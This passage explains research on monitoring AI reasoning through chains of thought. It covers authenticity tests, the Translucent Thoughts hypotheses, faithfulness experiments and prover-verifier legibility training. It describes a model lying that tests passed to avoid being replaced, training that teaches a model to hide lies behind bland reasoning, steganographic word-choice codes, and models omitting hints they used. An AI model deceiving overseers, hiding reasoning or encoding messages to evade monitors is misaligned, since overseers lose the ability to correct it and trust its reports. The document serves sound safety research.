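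Causal responsibility is the easiest part to test because overseers can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. They could delete the sentence about being replaced and see whether the report changes. Lanham described several tests of authenticity, but kept them behind a simple puzzle so that automated programs wouldn't copy them into the training text of future models. She said the tests gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof, even together. In July 2023 she published a follow-up post on measuring how faithful models' reasoning is.

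One reader wondered whether this condition made the problem any easier. The reader argued that a test that could confirm, for any model, that its visible reasoning is all of its reasoning would be an enormous advance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Building one might be as hard as getting a model to reveal everything it knows, which was an unsolved problem. Another reader pointed out that people deceive themselves even in private, inventing acceptable reasons for decisions they have already made, and asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham replied that the tests should ideally detect reasoning that had no effect on the conclusion, and that if they failed, a suitable way of building or prompting the model might still give some assurance.

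### Making a model depend on its text

The simplest way to make a model rely on written reasoning is to give it fewer layers. Each pass then performs fewer sequential steps, so the model has to do more of its reasoning in the text. Lanham also thought that a shallow model would be less able to anticipate and evade the tests. But the extra written steps would have to make up for the weaker passes, because she wanted authentic reasoners to be good enough for developers to choose them over ordinary models.

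She also considered training the model against an adversary, a second network that tries to work out the final answer from the model's internal numbers while the model is still reasoning. If the adversary can already find 45 when the model has written only "Shawna is", the model probably doesn't need the rest of its working. Training would then adjust the model so that the adversary fails. She called this far from a complete solution. One obvious problem is that the model might keep the early answer in a form the adversary can't read.

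In her reply to the reader who worried about self-deception, she mentioned selection-inference, a DeepMind method that spreads the reasoning over several separate windows of text. She thought this might leave less room for a long chain of reasoning toward a conclusion the model already favored. The method resembles Ought's approach, in which each worker sees only one piece of the problem.

### Two uses for the reasoning

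If the model's reasoning were authentic, an overseer could use it to filter the model's actions. Automated tools, possibly simpler than the model, would scan the reasoning for deception or power-seeking before the model acted. If they found any, they would block the action and raise an alarm. In the software example, the manager would not receive the false report.

Monitoring would constantly flag a model that always reasons badly, making the model useless. Lanham therefore suggested that developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning. She warned that this would optimize against the tool used to see inside the model, and could push the model to obscure its reasoning. She advised developers who did this to watch especially for hidden messages in the text.

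Some invented scores show how this could happen. The manager rates the report from 0 to 1, and a reader gives the reasoning 1 point for being acceptable or 0 for being unacceptable:

| What the model writes first | What it reports | Score for the report | Score for the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There's a serious bug, and the manager needs to know | A serious bug | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
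| They'll replace me if I report the bug, so I'll lie | All tests passed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The results look fine overall | All tests passed | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

If training uses only the report's score, lying openly and lying after a bland sentence both earn 0.9. The model learns to lie but gains nothing by hiding the lie, so the filter can still catch it. If training also rewards acceptable reasoning, honesty scores higher than open lying, as the developer wanted. But lying after a bland sentence scores highest, and the filter can't catch it.

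This outcome isn't certain, because the model has to come across the bland lie during training, and a developer who also punished false reports could change the ranking. But a developer can't tell from the scores whether a model has stopped considering lies or only stopped writing about them. In 2022 this was a caution about one of two options, and by 2025 it had become the main argument for leaving a model's reasoning untrained.

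### Harms that nobody plans

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that overseers might have no harmful intent to find. He guessed that in more than 99% of cases where people drive a species to extinction, nobody sets out to do it. People spray a pesticide or clear a forest, and the species dies as a side effect. If an AI wiped out humanity in the same way, for example by building something that drastically changed the environment, it might never think about killing anyone. An overseer reading its plan would have to work out independently that it was deadly.

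Developers could tell the AI to consider whether its plans will kill people. Wentworth thought this would fix that harm but leave countless others, since nobody will think of all the right questions in advance.

Lanham replied that she was trying to stop models from reasoning in ways people would disapprove of, and that many other dangers would remain even if she succeeded. Another participant suggested asking the AI which questions to ask, using many different models that could communicate only in readable text. Wentworth answered that this is the same as asking the AI what to do, which is safe only if the AI is already aligned. When someone else suggested training models on varied examples where they ought to consider human welfare, Wentworth gave that about a 10% chance of working.

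He was right about the limits of the method, and Lanham largely accepted them. Reading an engineer's notes will show whether she is taking bribes, but not a weakness in the bridge that she hasn't noticed. The method is still valuable if deliberate deception is a large part of the danger, but the two disagreed about whether it is.

Wentworth also quoted a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In it, Yudkowsky warned, as Lanham did, that training against the thoughts people can read also trains against their ability to read them.

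### The legibility penalty

Another commenter described a "legibility penalty", meaning that a model that has to justify each decision will do worse than one that doesn't, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. An experienced doctor, for example, may see that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. *Limits to Legibility*, an essay about demanding explanations from experts, argues that mastery often consists of having a well-trained black box in one's head. It also suggests thinking of the mind as running one process to reach conclusions and another to justify them. If so, an overseer who insists on reasons may get a good justification for a worse decision.

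The commenter exempted mathematical proofs and programming, where others can check the result however its author arrived at it.

Someone else agreed that the performance penalty was the main concern, both for externalized reasoning and for Ought's decomposed tasks. This person argued that AI had long been moving toward systems trained as a whole, whose internal workings people can't read. Adding readable parts might help for a while, but a bigger system trained as a whole would eventually perform better. This person still saw some hope, because so much of the economy now consists of remote work that people can already explain and check. A controller for a fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain itself in words, but AI had not succeeded at physical control anyway.

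The first commenter also doubted that models would put everything they knew into their text, because they learn to imitate one person's reasoning at a time and few people are experts in two distant fields. The reply was that a model has read many conversations, so a developer could prompt it with a debate between an economist and a historian about the causes of the Second World War. But the model would then combine the two fields only as well as two such people would, and people aren't very good at learning from each other's opinions.

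### Drift away from ordinary language

The same commenter predicted that training a model on whether its conclusions are correct would make its reasoning drift away from human language. People use many words to express little information. A model rewarded for correct conclusions benefits from packing more into each word, or from inventing ways to express things that people never say, such as the many vague statistical associations that networks learn.

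Developers could penalize the model for writing text to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. The commenter objected that this would only keep the reasoning looking human. A model could write ordinary sentences and still use them for something other than their ordinary meaning.

Another participant was more concerned with how each step affected the next than with how the words looked. Researchers could corrupt some words of the chain of thought, or some of the network's internal numbers, and see what changed. This would detect steps that have no effect on what follows. It would be less informative about a model that uses ordinary words in an unusual way, because corrupting those words would change the answer too.

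Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought called Lanham's proposal promising and close to his group's bet on supervising process. He also wanted reasoning that was authentic and performed as well as systems trained end to end, meaning that the whole reasoning process is adjusted at once to improve the final result. Lanham had left that option open, but Ought avoided it. Ought preferred its usual method of splitting the work into steps that don't share the larger context, which Stuhlmüller saw as a way to enforce completeness and causal responsibility.

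This also removes the pressure toward drift. As long as nobody trains the cost estimator on the company's returns, nothing pushes it to report costs that are 20% too low. But Stuhlmüller's version probably has a larger legibility penalty, because a model that can see the whole problem may notice things that its separated copies miss. He expected the method to handle more complex tasks than a single long chain of thought could, but Ought's small experiments had not established this.

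### A bet on the way things were going

Lanham liked that developers already used chain of thought to get better answers, but her post didn't argue that they would continue to. In a later interview, while working at Anthropic, she said she had become more worried that ordinary progress would make the research useless, because some new technique might give models more time to think without producing anything readable. She still thought a few people should bet on the current approach continuing, since no specific alternative was more likely.

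In March 2023 Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, gave reasons for expecting it to continue. He called his position the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses. They concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks:

- The first AGIs will have large language models at their core.
- A language model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
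- Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, for example in notes to themselves or in messages to other models.

Roger called this picture "likely", but he thought that if AGI arrives before 2030, there was only about a 20% chance that all its hypotheses were right.

He expected language models to be at the core because only they seemed able to make plans about the real world and judge them. Vision systems can't do this, and programs such as AlphaGo search through possible moves only in worlds with fixed rules. By "English" he meant any language with a lot of human text. Models learn most of what they know from such text, so it should be the easiest language for them to reason in. To think in a private code, or to carry internal numbers directly from one pass to the next, a model would have to develop new mechanisms. Training would rarely reward this, because the mechanisms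 would help only after thousands of steps.

He also considered the bottleneck of writing one word at a time an advantage, because it forces the model to choose one line of thought and discard the noise, as people seem to do when they think. He admitted that reinforcement learning might be more powerful than he expected and teach models a much better language that nobody could read.

### Counting steps

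A single pass gets at most one step per layer. Roger expected no AGI built before 2030 to have more than about 2,000 layers, and he thought that 2,000 steps were too few to plan the defeat of humanity. Writing gives a model many more. In a model with 80 layers, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, each useful token adds another 80 steps:

| | Passes that help | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate answer | 1 | 80 |
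| 25 useful tokens | 25 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 tokens, one in ten useful | 400 | 32,000 |

With 4,000 tokens, the model gets 16 times as many steps as Roger's limit for one pass. He counted only one token in ten because most words in a text don't contain a result that later words depend on.

Roger extrapolated the limit of 2,000 layers from a set of models in which the number of layers grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.3. Chinchilla has 80 layers and 70 billion weights. A model with 3,000 trillion weights would have about 43,000 times as many weights, and 43,000 to the power 0.3 is about 25, which gives 2,000 layers. Roger estimated that training such a model would take about 10³³ arithmetic operations, a billion times his estimate for a model of Chinchilla's size. He called the calculation highly speculative. Other fits to the data gave 1,270 or 1,820 layers, which would have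 strengthened his argument.

His belief that 2,000 steps are too few is less well supported. He said that it "doesn't feel enough" and noted, as partial support, that a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a person who spends two minutes working out a deceptive plan has time for 120,000 steps in a row. But a trained network may use its steps more efficiently than a brain does, and developers could design networks with more steps inside each pass. Measurements from 2026 of what models can do without written steps give firmer evidence on this question.

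A model might also act dangerously without planning, by following a habit it had learned in training. Roger doubted that training would teach a model to take over the world this way, because carrying out the first 1% of a takeover plan earns no reward. He expected models to learn simpler habits, such as telling users what they want to hear. But he conceded that a model that was extremely good at hacking might need no elaborate plan, and could do enormous damage by acting out a plot from science fiction.

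### Why the text needn't be honest

Roger thought two of Lanham's demands, completeness and causal responsibility, were too strict. Completeness requires a model to write out every important step, even those it could do without writing, which would make it much weaker at many tasks. Completeness is also hard to define, because nobody has a clear account of what a step is. Causal responsibility is hard to achieve because the human writing that models learn from is full of wrong justifications, and because people's own reasons often depend on context and style they aren't aware of.

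He argued that overseers didn't need either. A model that recalls the answer 45 and then invents two multiplications to explain it has misled the reader about something harmless. The dangerous tasks are very difficult ones, such as planning a takeover, and if his hypotheses are correct, a model can't do those without writing out at least some of the relevant steps. An overseer therefore wouldn't miss a real plan, but would get some false alarms, because a model that invents reasons will sometimes invent alarming ones.

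This makes the problem much easier. Lanham's overseer needs a way to test whether the text matches the process behind it, which would in effect solve much of interpretability. Roger's overseer only needs to know what a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and researchers can estimate that by giving models hard problems without letting them write out their reasoning. But his overseer still depends on the text not hiding anything crucial, which is the part of authenticity he kept.

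### Hidden messages in ordinary prose

Steganography is hiding information in text that reads as ordinary. Roger took up the writer Gwern's argument that models could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model must pick one of four options after writing a short explanation, and partway through, its calculations favor the third. It could record this by starting the next sentence with "hence", in a code where "so" means the first option, "thus" the second and "therefore" the fourth. A later pass could then use the word to continue from there, and the reader would notice nothing. Each choice among four words stores two bits of information, so ten choices store 20 bits, enough to pick out one possibility in about a million.

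A model could learn to hide reasoning in its word choice without any wish to deceive. If raters reward right answers and short explanations, any accidental link between word choice and results lets the model reason more without writing more, and training strengthens the link. Developers may be slow to remove it, because it makes the model more accurate. Some might even teach models to hide information so that they can identify text their models wrote. Roger thought that a model trained only on human writing would hide nothing crucial. But once text with hidden messages is common on the internet, a model that learns to predict text will also learn the codes.

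Twenty bits are far from a plan to defeat humanity. But a model with 80 layers needs only 25 useful hidden tokens to reach the 2,000 steps that Roger allows for one pass. He didn't claim that a plan becomes possible at that point, and his comparison with people suggests that it would take far more. Still, his argument about depth is of little use to an overseer who can't limit how much the text conceals.

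For this reason he wrote that AIs with translucent thoughts "are not safe by default". He listed several remedies, all of which he expected to be hard. Developers could tamper with a model's text between steps, which would provably limit how much information it can pass to itself but would make the model perform somewhat worse. They could look for ways to detect or decipher the codes. They could also adjust models by methods too weak to build the machinery for a code, such as changing only the last layer, and train only on text from before models began hiding things.

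A participant in a later forum discussion suggested a version of the tampering with little computational overhead. A second AI would rephrase everything the model had written except the last 20 words or so. This would destroy a code hidden in the choice of synonyms but preserve an argument in plain English, so a sharp drop in performance would suggest a code. The rephrasing could be limited to training, so it would not slow the finished model.

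### How rarely an overseer may miss

Someone still has to read the plain text, and a large system might contain thousands of models sending messages to one another. Roger imagined an oversight system that summarizes these messages and pauses the work whenever a model comes up with a new concept, until people understand it. Several independent teams would read the messages on critical tasks. He thought reading plans would be easier than judging actions, because the reader doesn't have to predict a plan's effects on the world. Wentworth's objection applies here too, since a plan can be deadly even if none of the reasoning in it is about causing harm.

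If the models produce one deceptive plan an hour and the overseers miss one in a million, the chance that at least one plan gets through in ten years (87,600 hours) is about 8%. If each plan they catch lets developers adjust the models so that the next takes 1% longer to appear than the last, the models produce only about 680 plans in ten years, and the chance falls below 0.1% (Roger gives 0.06%).

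If the adjustment makes the models plan less deception, the risk falls by a factor of more than 100. If it instead teaches them to hide their planning, the overseers also see fewer and fewer deceptive plans, but their miss rate rises far above one in a million. Lanham's warning about fine-tuning applies directly to this adjustment, on which Roger's favorable numbers depend.

### Three standards compared

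In Roger's description of a safe system, the text contains exactly the information a person would take from it. This standard goes further than translucent thoughts and could fairly be called full transparency.

| Standard | What it demands of the text | What the model may still do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Includes every important step, hides nothing and produces the answer | Make honest mistakes | Tests that can confirm all this, and models that pass them and are still competitive |
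| Translucent | Is mostly readable, and contains some of the work on any very hard task | Skip easy steps, invent justifications, hide information | Weak single passes, and English as the easiest language for models to reason in |
| Fully transparent | Carries exactly the information that a person would take from it | Skip easy steps, invent justifications | Developers preventing or removing hidden messages, as well as weak single passes |

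The translucent standard describes what Roger expected to happen without special effort, while developers would have to work to meet the others. One reader doubted even the translucent standard, expecting training for performance to disrupt the readable text, but thought a developer willing to accept the drawbacks of keeping it might succeed.

Participants in the forum discussion about rephrasing also disagreed about the likelihood of the favorable case, in which AI can automate research and development but can't do serious goal-directed planning in a single pass. One put the chance at around 15%. Another thought it much higher, and could imagine people who do nearly all of their conscious thinking as inner speech and would be excellent researchers but hopeless at scheming without it. The post's author found the idea incoherent because he thought automating research requires that kind of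 planning. The first participant replied that such a system could plan well, but only in words.

Nobody in that exchange thought weak passes would be enough if developers kept training the text itself. One participant expected developers to do this by default, applying people's ratings to the whole chain of thought. Another proposed dropping the ratings and having experts write better answers for the model to imitate, which would give the model no reason to develop a code. The reply was that this would probably work against sophisticated hiding, but that labs were unlikely to pay for it while it was unclear whether the cheaper method would fail.

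## Testing whether written reasoning matches the real process, from 2023

Lanham's proposal depended on tests of authenticity that nobody had yet published. Researchers published several in 2023, calling the property they tested faithfulness. Because nobody could read a model's real process to compare it with the text, they changed something whose effect they could predict, such as a remark in the question or a sentence in the reasoning, and looked at what happened to the text and the answer. The models they tested and the percentages they reported are long out of date, but later researchers still build on the methods.

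### Biases that the explanation leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted biases in prompts that asked GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 difficult multiple-choice questions, often after a few solved examples. In one version, the researchers reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user said which option they thought was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models justified their new answers step by step while almost never mentioning the pattern or the user's opinion. The models also wrote reasoning to justify answers that were biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

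Suppose the question about Shawna's father lists 75 as option (A). The examples might lead a model to write that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and choose (A). An overseer who spots the error will conclude that the model misread a sentence, and won't learn that the examples caused the error. If the model is ranking job applicants, its written reasoning may contain no error for the overseer to spot.

### Tampering with the reasoning

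At Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and altered the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question the model wrote 100 samples of reasoning, most of them three to six sentences long, which the researchers altered in four ways:

| What they did to the reasoning | What this could reveal | What they found |
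|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer | The model had already settled on its answer | Depended heavily on the task |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The model was ignoring its own text | Depended heavily on the task |
| Had another model reword the beginning, then let the first model continue | The choice of words carried hidden information | Accuracy hardly changed |
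| Replaced all of it with dots | The extra computation helped, whatever the text said | No gain in accuracy |

In one question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in its written reasoning to 20%. Continuing from there, the model got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

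On some questions, the model's answer barely depended on its written reasoning. The researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer as they let it keep more of its reasoning, and used the area above that curve as a score. A score of 0 means shortening the reasoning never changed the answer, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the text.

| Question set | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
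|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but to fewer than 10% of the science questions. On LogiQA the model relied on its reasoning a good deal but gained almost no accuracy from it, and on HellaSwag it did worse with reasoning than without it.

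The results for rewording and dots were reassuring about steganography. If the model had been storing information in its choice between "so" and "thus", rewording would have lowered its accuracy. However, the model had not been trained to produce long chains of thought, so the finding may not apply to later models.

On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning also changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. To find out why, Lanham and colleagues gave models of various sizes sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to add. Answers depended less on the written steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters. Few developers would want to do that, and an overseer's hardest problems need the most capable model.

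Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, and presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. A model that passed all of them could still be unfaithful in a way nobody had thought of.

### When ignoring the text is sensible

A 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects that such tests measure something other than faithfulness. Suppose an experimenter takes control of your voice, makes you say "Everyone in France speaks Italian, and the language most commonly spoken in Paris is", and then lets you choose the last word. If you say "French", you are correct, but the experiment counts you as unfaithful.

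A large model that finds a planted mistake in an easy sum is in the same position. It answers correctly because it doesn't need the text, and its faithfulness score falls. The essay argues that these experiments test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be honest. A model might accurately write down steps it had already completed internally, or its answer might depend on the text through a hidden code.

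This seems right about the inserted mistakes, and it probably explains much of the effect of size. It doesn't account for the results with planted biases, where nobody inserted text into the model's reasoning. The model chose a worse answer because of the user's remark and then gave a different reason for it.

### Answering the parts separately

If one long text lets a bias affect every step, developers could break the text up, as Ought had wanted to. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model closely related to Claude 1.3. When asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first wrote two smaller questions about when each band formed. Fresh copies of the model answered them (1996 and 2004) without seeing the original question. The model then used those answers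 to answer the original question.

The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its smaller questions in a single text. They used 1,200 questions from four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to planted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
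| Smaller questions, one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Smaller questions, answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

The last column averages two of the biases that Turpin and colleagues had used. The pattern of (A) answers had little effect here, although Turpin and colleagues had measured a 4.7-point drop. Most of the drop came from the user's wrong suggestion, which lowered scores by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought and by 9.2 points with separate answers. A copy of the model that is asked only when Paramore formed doesn't see the suggestion, so its answer can't be affected. But the model still sees the suggestion when it splits up the question and when it combines the answers, which probably explains the remaining drop.

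The method lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The model got 79.7% right with solved examples but no written reasoning, so separating the answers lost about two thirds of the accuracy gained from written reasoning. The model sometimes wrote smaller questions that made no sense without the original one, and then asked them again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training might reduce the loss. Their experiment is still some of the best support for Ought's view that separation limits what can influence a step, but the questions were short and didn't require a deep tree of workers to answer.

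### Reasoning models and their hints

People continued to treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the newer reasoning models were more open about what influenced them. They asked each question twice, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. The hint might be a user's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, a visual mark, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, or a note about unauthorized access. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

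When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so lack of room does not explain the omissions. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model usually mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Those percentages don't hold for reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Acknowledgment was least common when the model had followed its own earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%).

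A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognize a hint's influence and suppress it in the final answer. The gap could also arise because final answers are much shorter and have less reason to mention hints. Either way, an overseer who reads only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

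The figures also depend on the classification method. Young reports that three automated classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. When the hint was a user's opinion, the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute this test, arguing that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short narrative can include everything that influenced a network. They had small Llama and Gemma models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance was nearly 90% for one Gemma model and less than 50% for the others. When the hint was a mark or a line of metadata, more attempts made little difference.

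The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts already has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. An overseer usually reads only the attempt that led to the action. Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger point with other tests. Many of the texts that failed the hint test passed one of the others, for instance because the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots. Calling reasoning "unfaithful" therefore means little without naming the test.

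### Clues that take work

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, coauthored by Tamera Lanham. The paper proposed treating the chain of thought as a tool for work the model can't do without writing it out, rather than as an account of its thinking. Using a hint that says "the answer is (A)" takes no such work, so there is no reason to expect the hint in the text, whereas planning a sabotage probably does take work. Roger had made the same argument in 2023, without an experiment.

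The researchers first found a flaw in the earlier tests. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints, an evaluator could have counted those 16 changes as unfaithful uses of a hint. Chen and colleagues had corrected for random guessing, but a model that has ruled out some options guesses correctly more often than chance.

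METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and used only those that a model had failed all ten times. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues, some plain and some that needed calculation. One was a software engineer's note giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, counting spaces, so the answer is 4,056. The researchers made the model answer each clue immediately to find out which ones it could solve without writing out its reasoning.

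They also used two definitions of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This fails the strict definition because the model gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it includes every step from the clue to the answer.

Even with complicated clues, models were unreliable by the strict definition but almost perfect by the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing, and found three in which a model might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those, the model may have solved the original problem instead of using the clue.

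The researchers then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the trivial clues, where the reasoning was often unfaithful, since a model that suddenly produces the answer to a problem it was failing to solve looks suspicious whatever reason it gives.

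This is strong evidence that unfaithful written reasoning can be useful, but a company couldn't simply deploy the same detector. If one run in a thousand involved misconduct, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every correct one. The test was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an odd prompt that pushed the models to use them, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. Using a clue is only a stand-in for dangerous reasoning, and METR did not train any model to hide what it was doing.

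METR also says that models can behave badly in some ways without writing out any steps, such as flattering a user or taking an applicant's protected characteristics into account when reading a résumé. Turpin and colleagues had tested these behaviors, so the 2023 warning still applies in full to lenders and employers.

### Which tasks need the text?

METR's question concerns monitorability, the degree to which an observer can predict or detect a model's behavior from its chain of thought. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* measures this by scoring both how much a text spells out and whether it mentions a cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, against 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same developer. In 67% to 76% of cases, the models kept their correct answer despite the misleading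 cue. Earlier tests had counted those cases as faithful, but many of the texts never mentioned the cue.

In 2026 Arav Dhoot repeated a Google DeepMind experiment, which had found that Gemini models use simple hints silently but write out the work for complicated ones. He tested 11 models from six families on questions that they could usually answer correctly. The complicated hints encoded a wrong option in a small calculation. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it did without a hint. The increases ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the figure for GPT-5.5. With complicated hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Dhoot notes that a model might ignore a complicated hint because it can't decode it or because it is less inclined to cheat once it has to reason, and his experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

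He then measured how much each model needed to write by comparing its accuracy at decoding hints with and without a chain of thought. Most models needed to write out a multiplication of two multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly all the models solved simple logic puzzles without written steps, but two smaller ones needed them. An overseer therefore has to test each new model to learn which tasks force it to reason in writing.

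Evidence about a model's reasoning may also be available before it writes any text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. So for easy hints, much of what a monitor learns from the text is already determined by then.

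Dhoot's models often wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. When they followed a hint that they could have decoded silently, they mentioned it more than 70% of the time. Nobody had told them to hide it, and he suspects that some part of their training encouraged them to explain themselves. He warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor, because the task doesn't require it.

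## Training language models to be legible, from 2024

In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They wanted to know whether a reader could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and they set aside the question of faithfulness.

They adapted the 2021 prover-verifier game to language models and to grade-school word problems. The verifier still tries to be right and the prover still tries to convince it. They also proved a version of the 2021 theorem about a verifier that commits first. Most of the rest is different:

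| | 2021 game | 2024 game |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes or no | A word problem with a numerical answer |
| Prover's message | Tokens or lists of numbers | A solution in English |
| What the verifier judges | Whether the answer is yes | Whether the solution reaches the right number |
| Prover's aim | Always to get a yes | A right answer in one role, a wrong one in the other |
| Players | Two small networks | Two models from the GPT-4 family |
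| Training | Both players adjust together | The players take turns, in rounds |

On yes-or-no questions, a prover can always argue for yes, but a question like "How old is Shawna's father?" has no fixed side to argue. Kirchner and colleagues therefore prompted the same model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Under the sneaky prompt, the model had to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid, without pointing it out.

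### One round of training

The prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computing power in its initial training as the verifier. The researchers enlarged the set of problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave half to each player, so that the two never trained on the same problem. Each round then went as follows:

1. They collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
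2. They trained a fresh copy of the small verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They took a fresh copy of the large model, assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random for each problem, and had it write a batch of solutions.
4. They scored the solutions with the verifier, compared the answers with the known correct ones, and adjusted the prover to earn more reward.
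5. They stopped once the sneaky role's wrong solutions looked as convincing to the verifier as the helpful role's right ones. Those wrong solutions went into the verifier's training material for the next round.

Only this training material changes between rounds, and it forces the prover to find a new trick each time.

The reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch. A solution with a below-average score gets −1, whatever its answer. Any other solution gains its score if the answer suits the role and loses it if not. Here are four possible solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, with invented scores that average 2:

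| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps, answer 45 | 4.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent misreading, answer 75 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rambling, answer 45 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obvious arithmetic slip, answer 36 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a rambling correct solution is penalized more than a fluent wrong one, whereas the theorem requires any solution with the right kind of answer to earn more than any solution without it. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because one that followed the theorem's ordering more closely worked worse. They suspect that under the stricter reward the two roles quickly settled into different styles, and the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a tiny classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the stricter reward,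 the classifier could identify the role throughout training, but under the adopted one it did no better than chance by the last round. Anil and colleagues had called this kind of giveaway a "tell".

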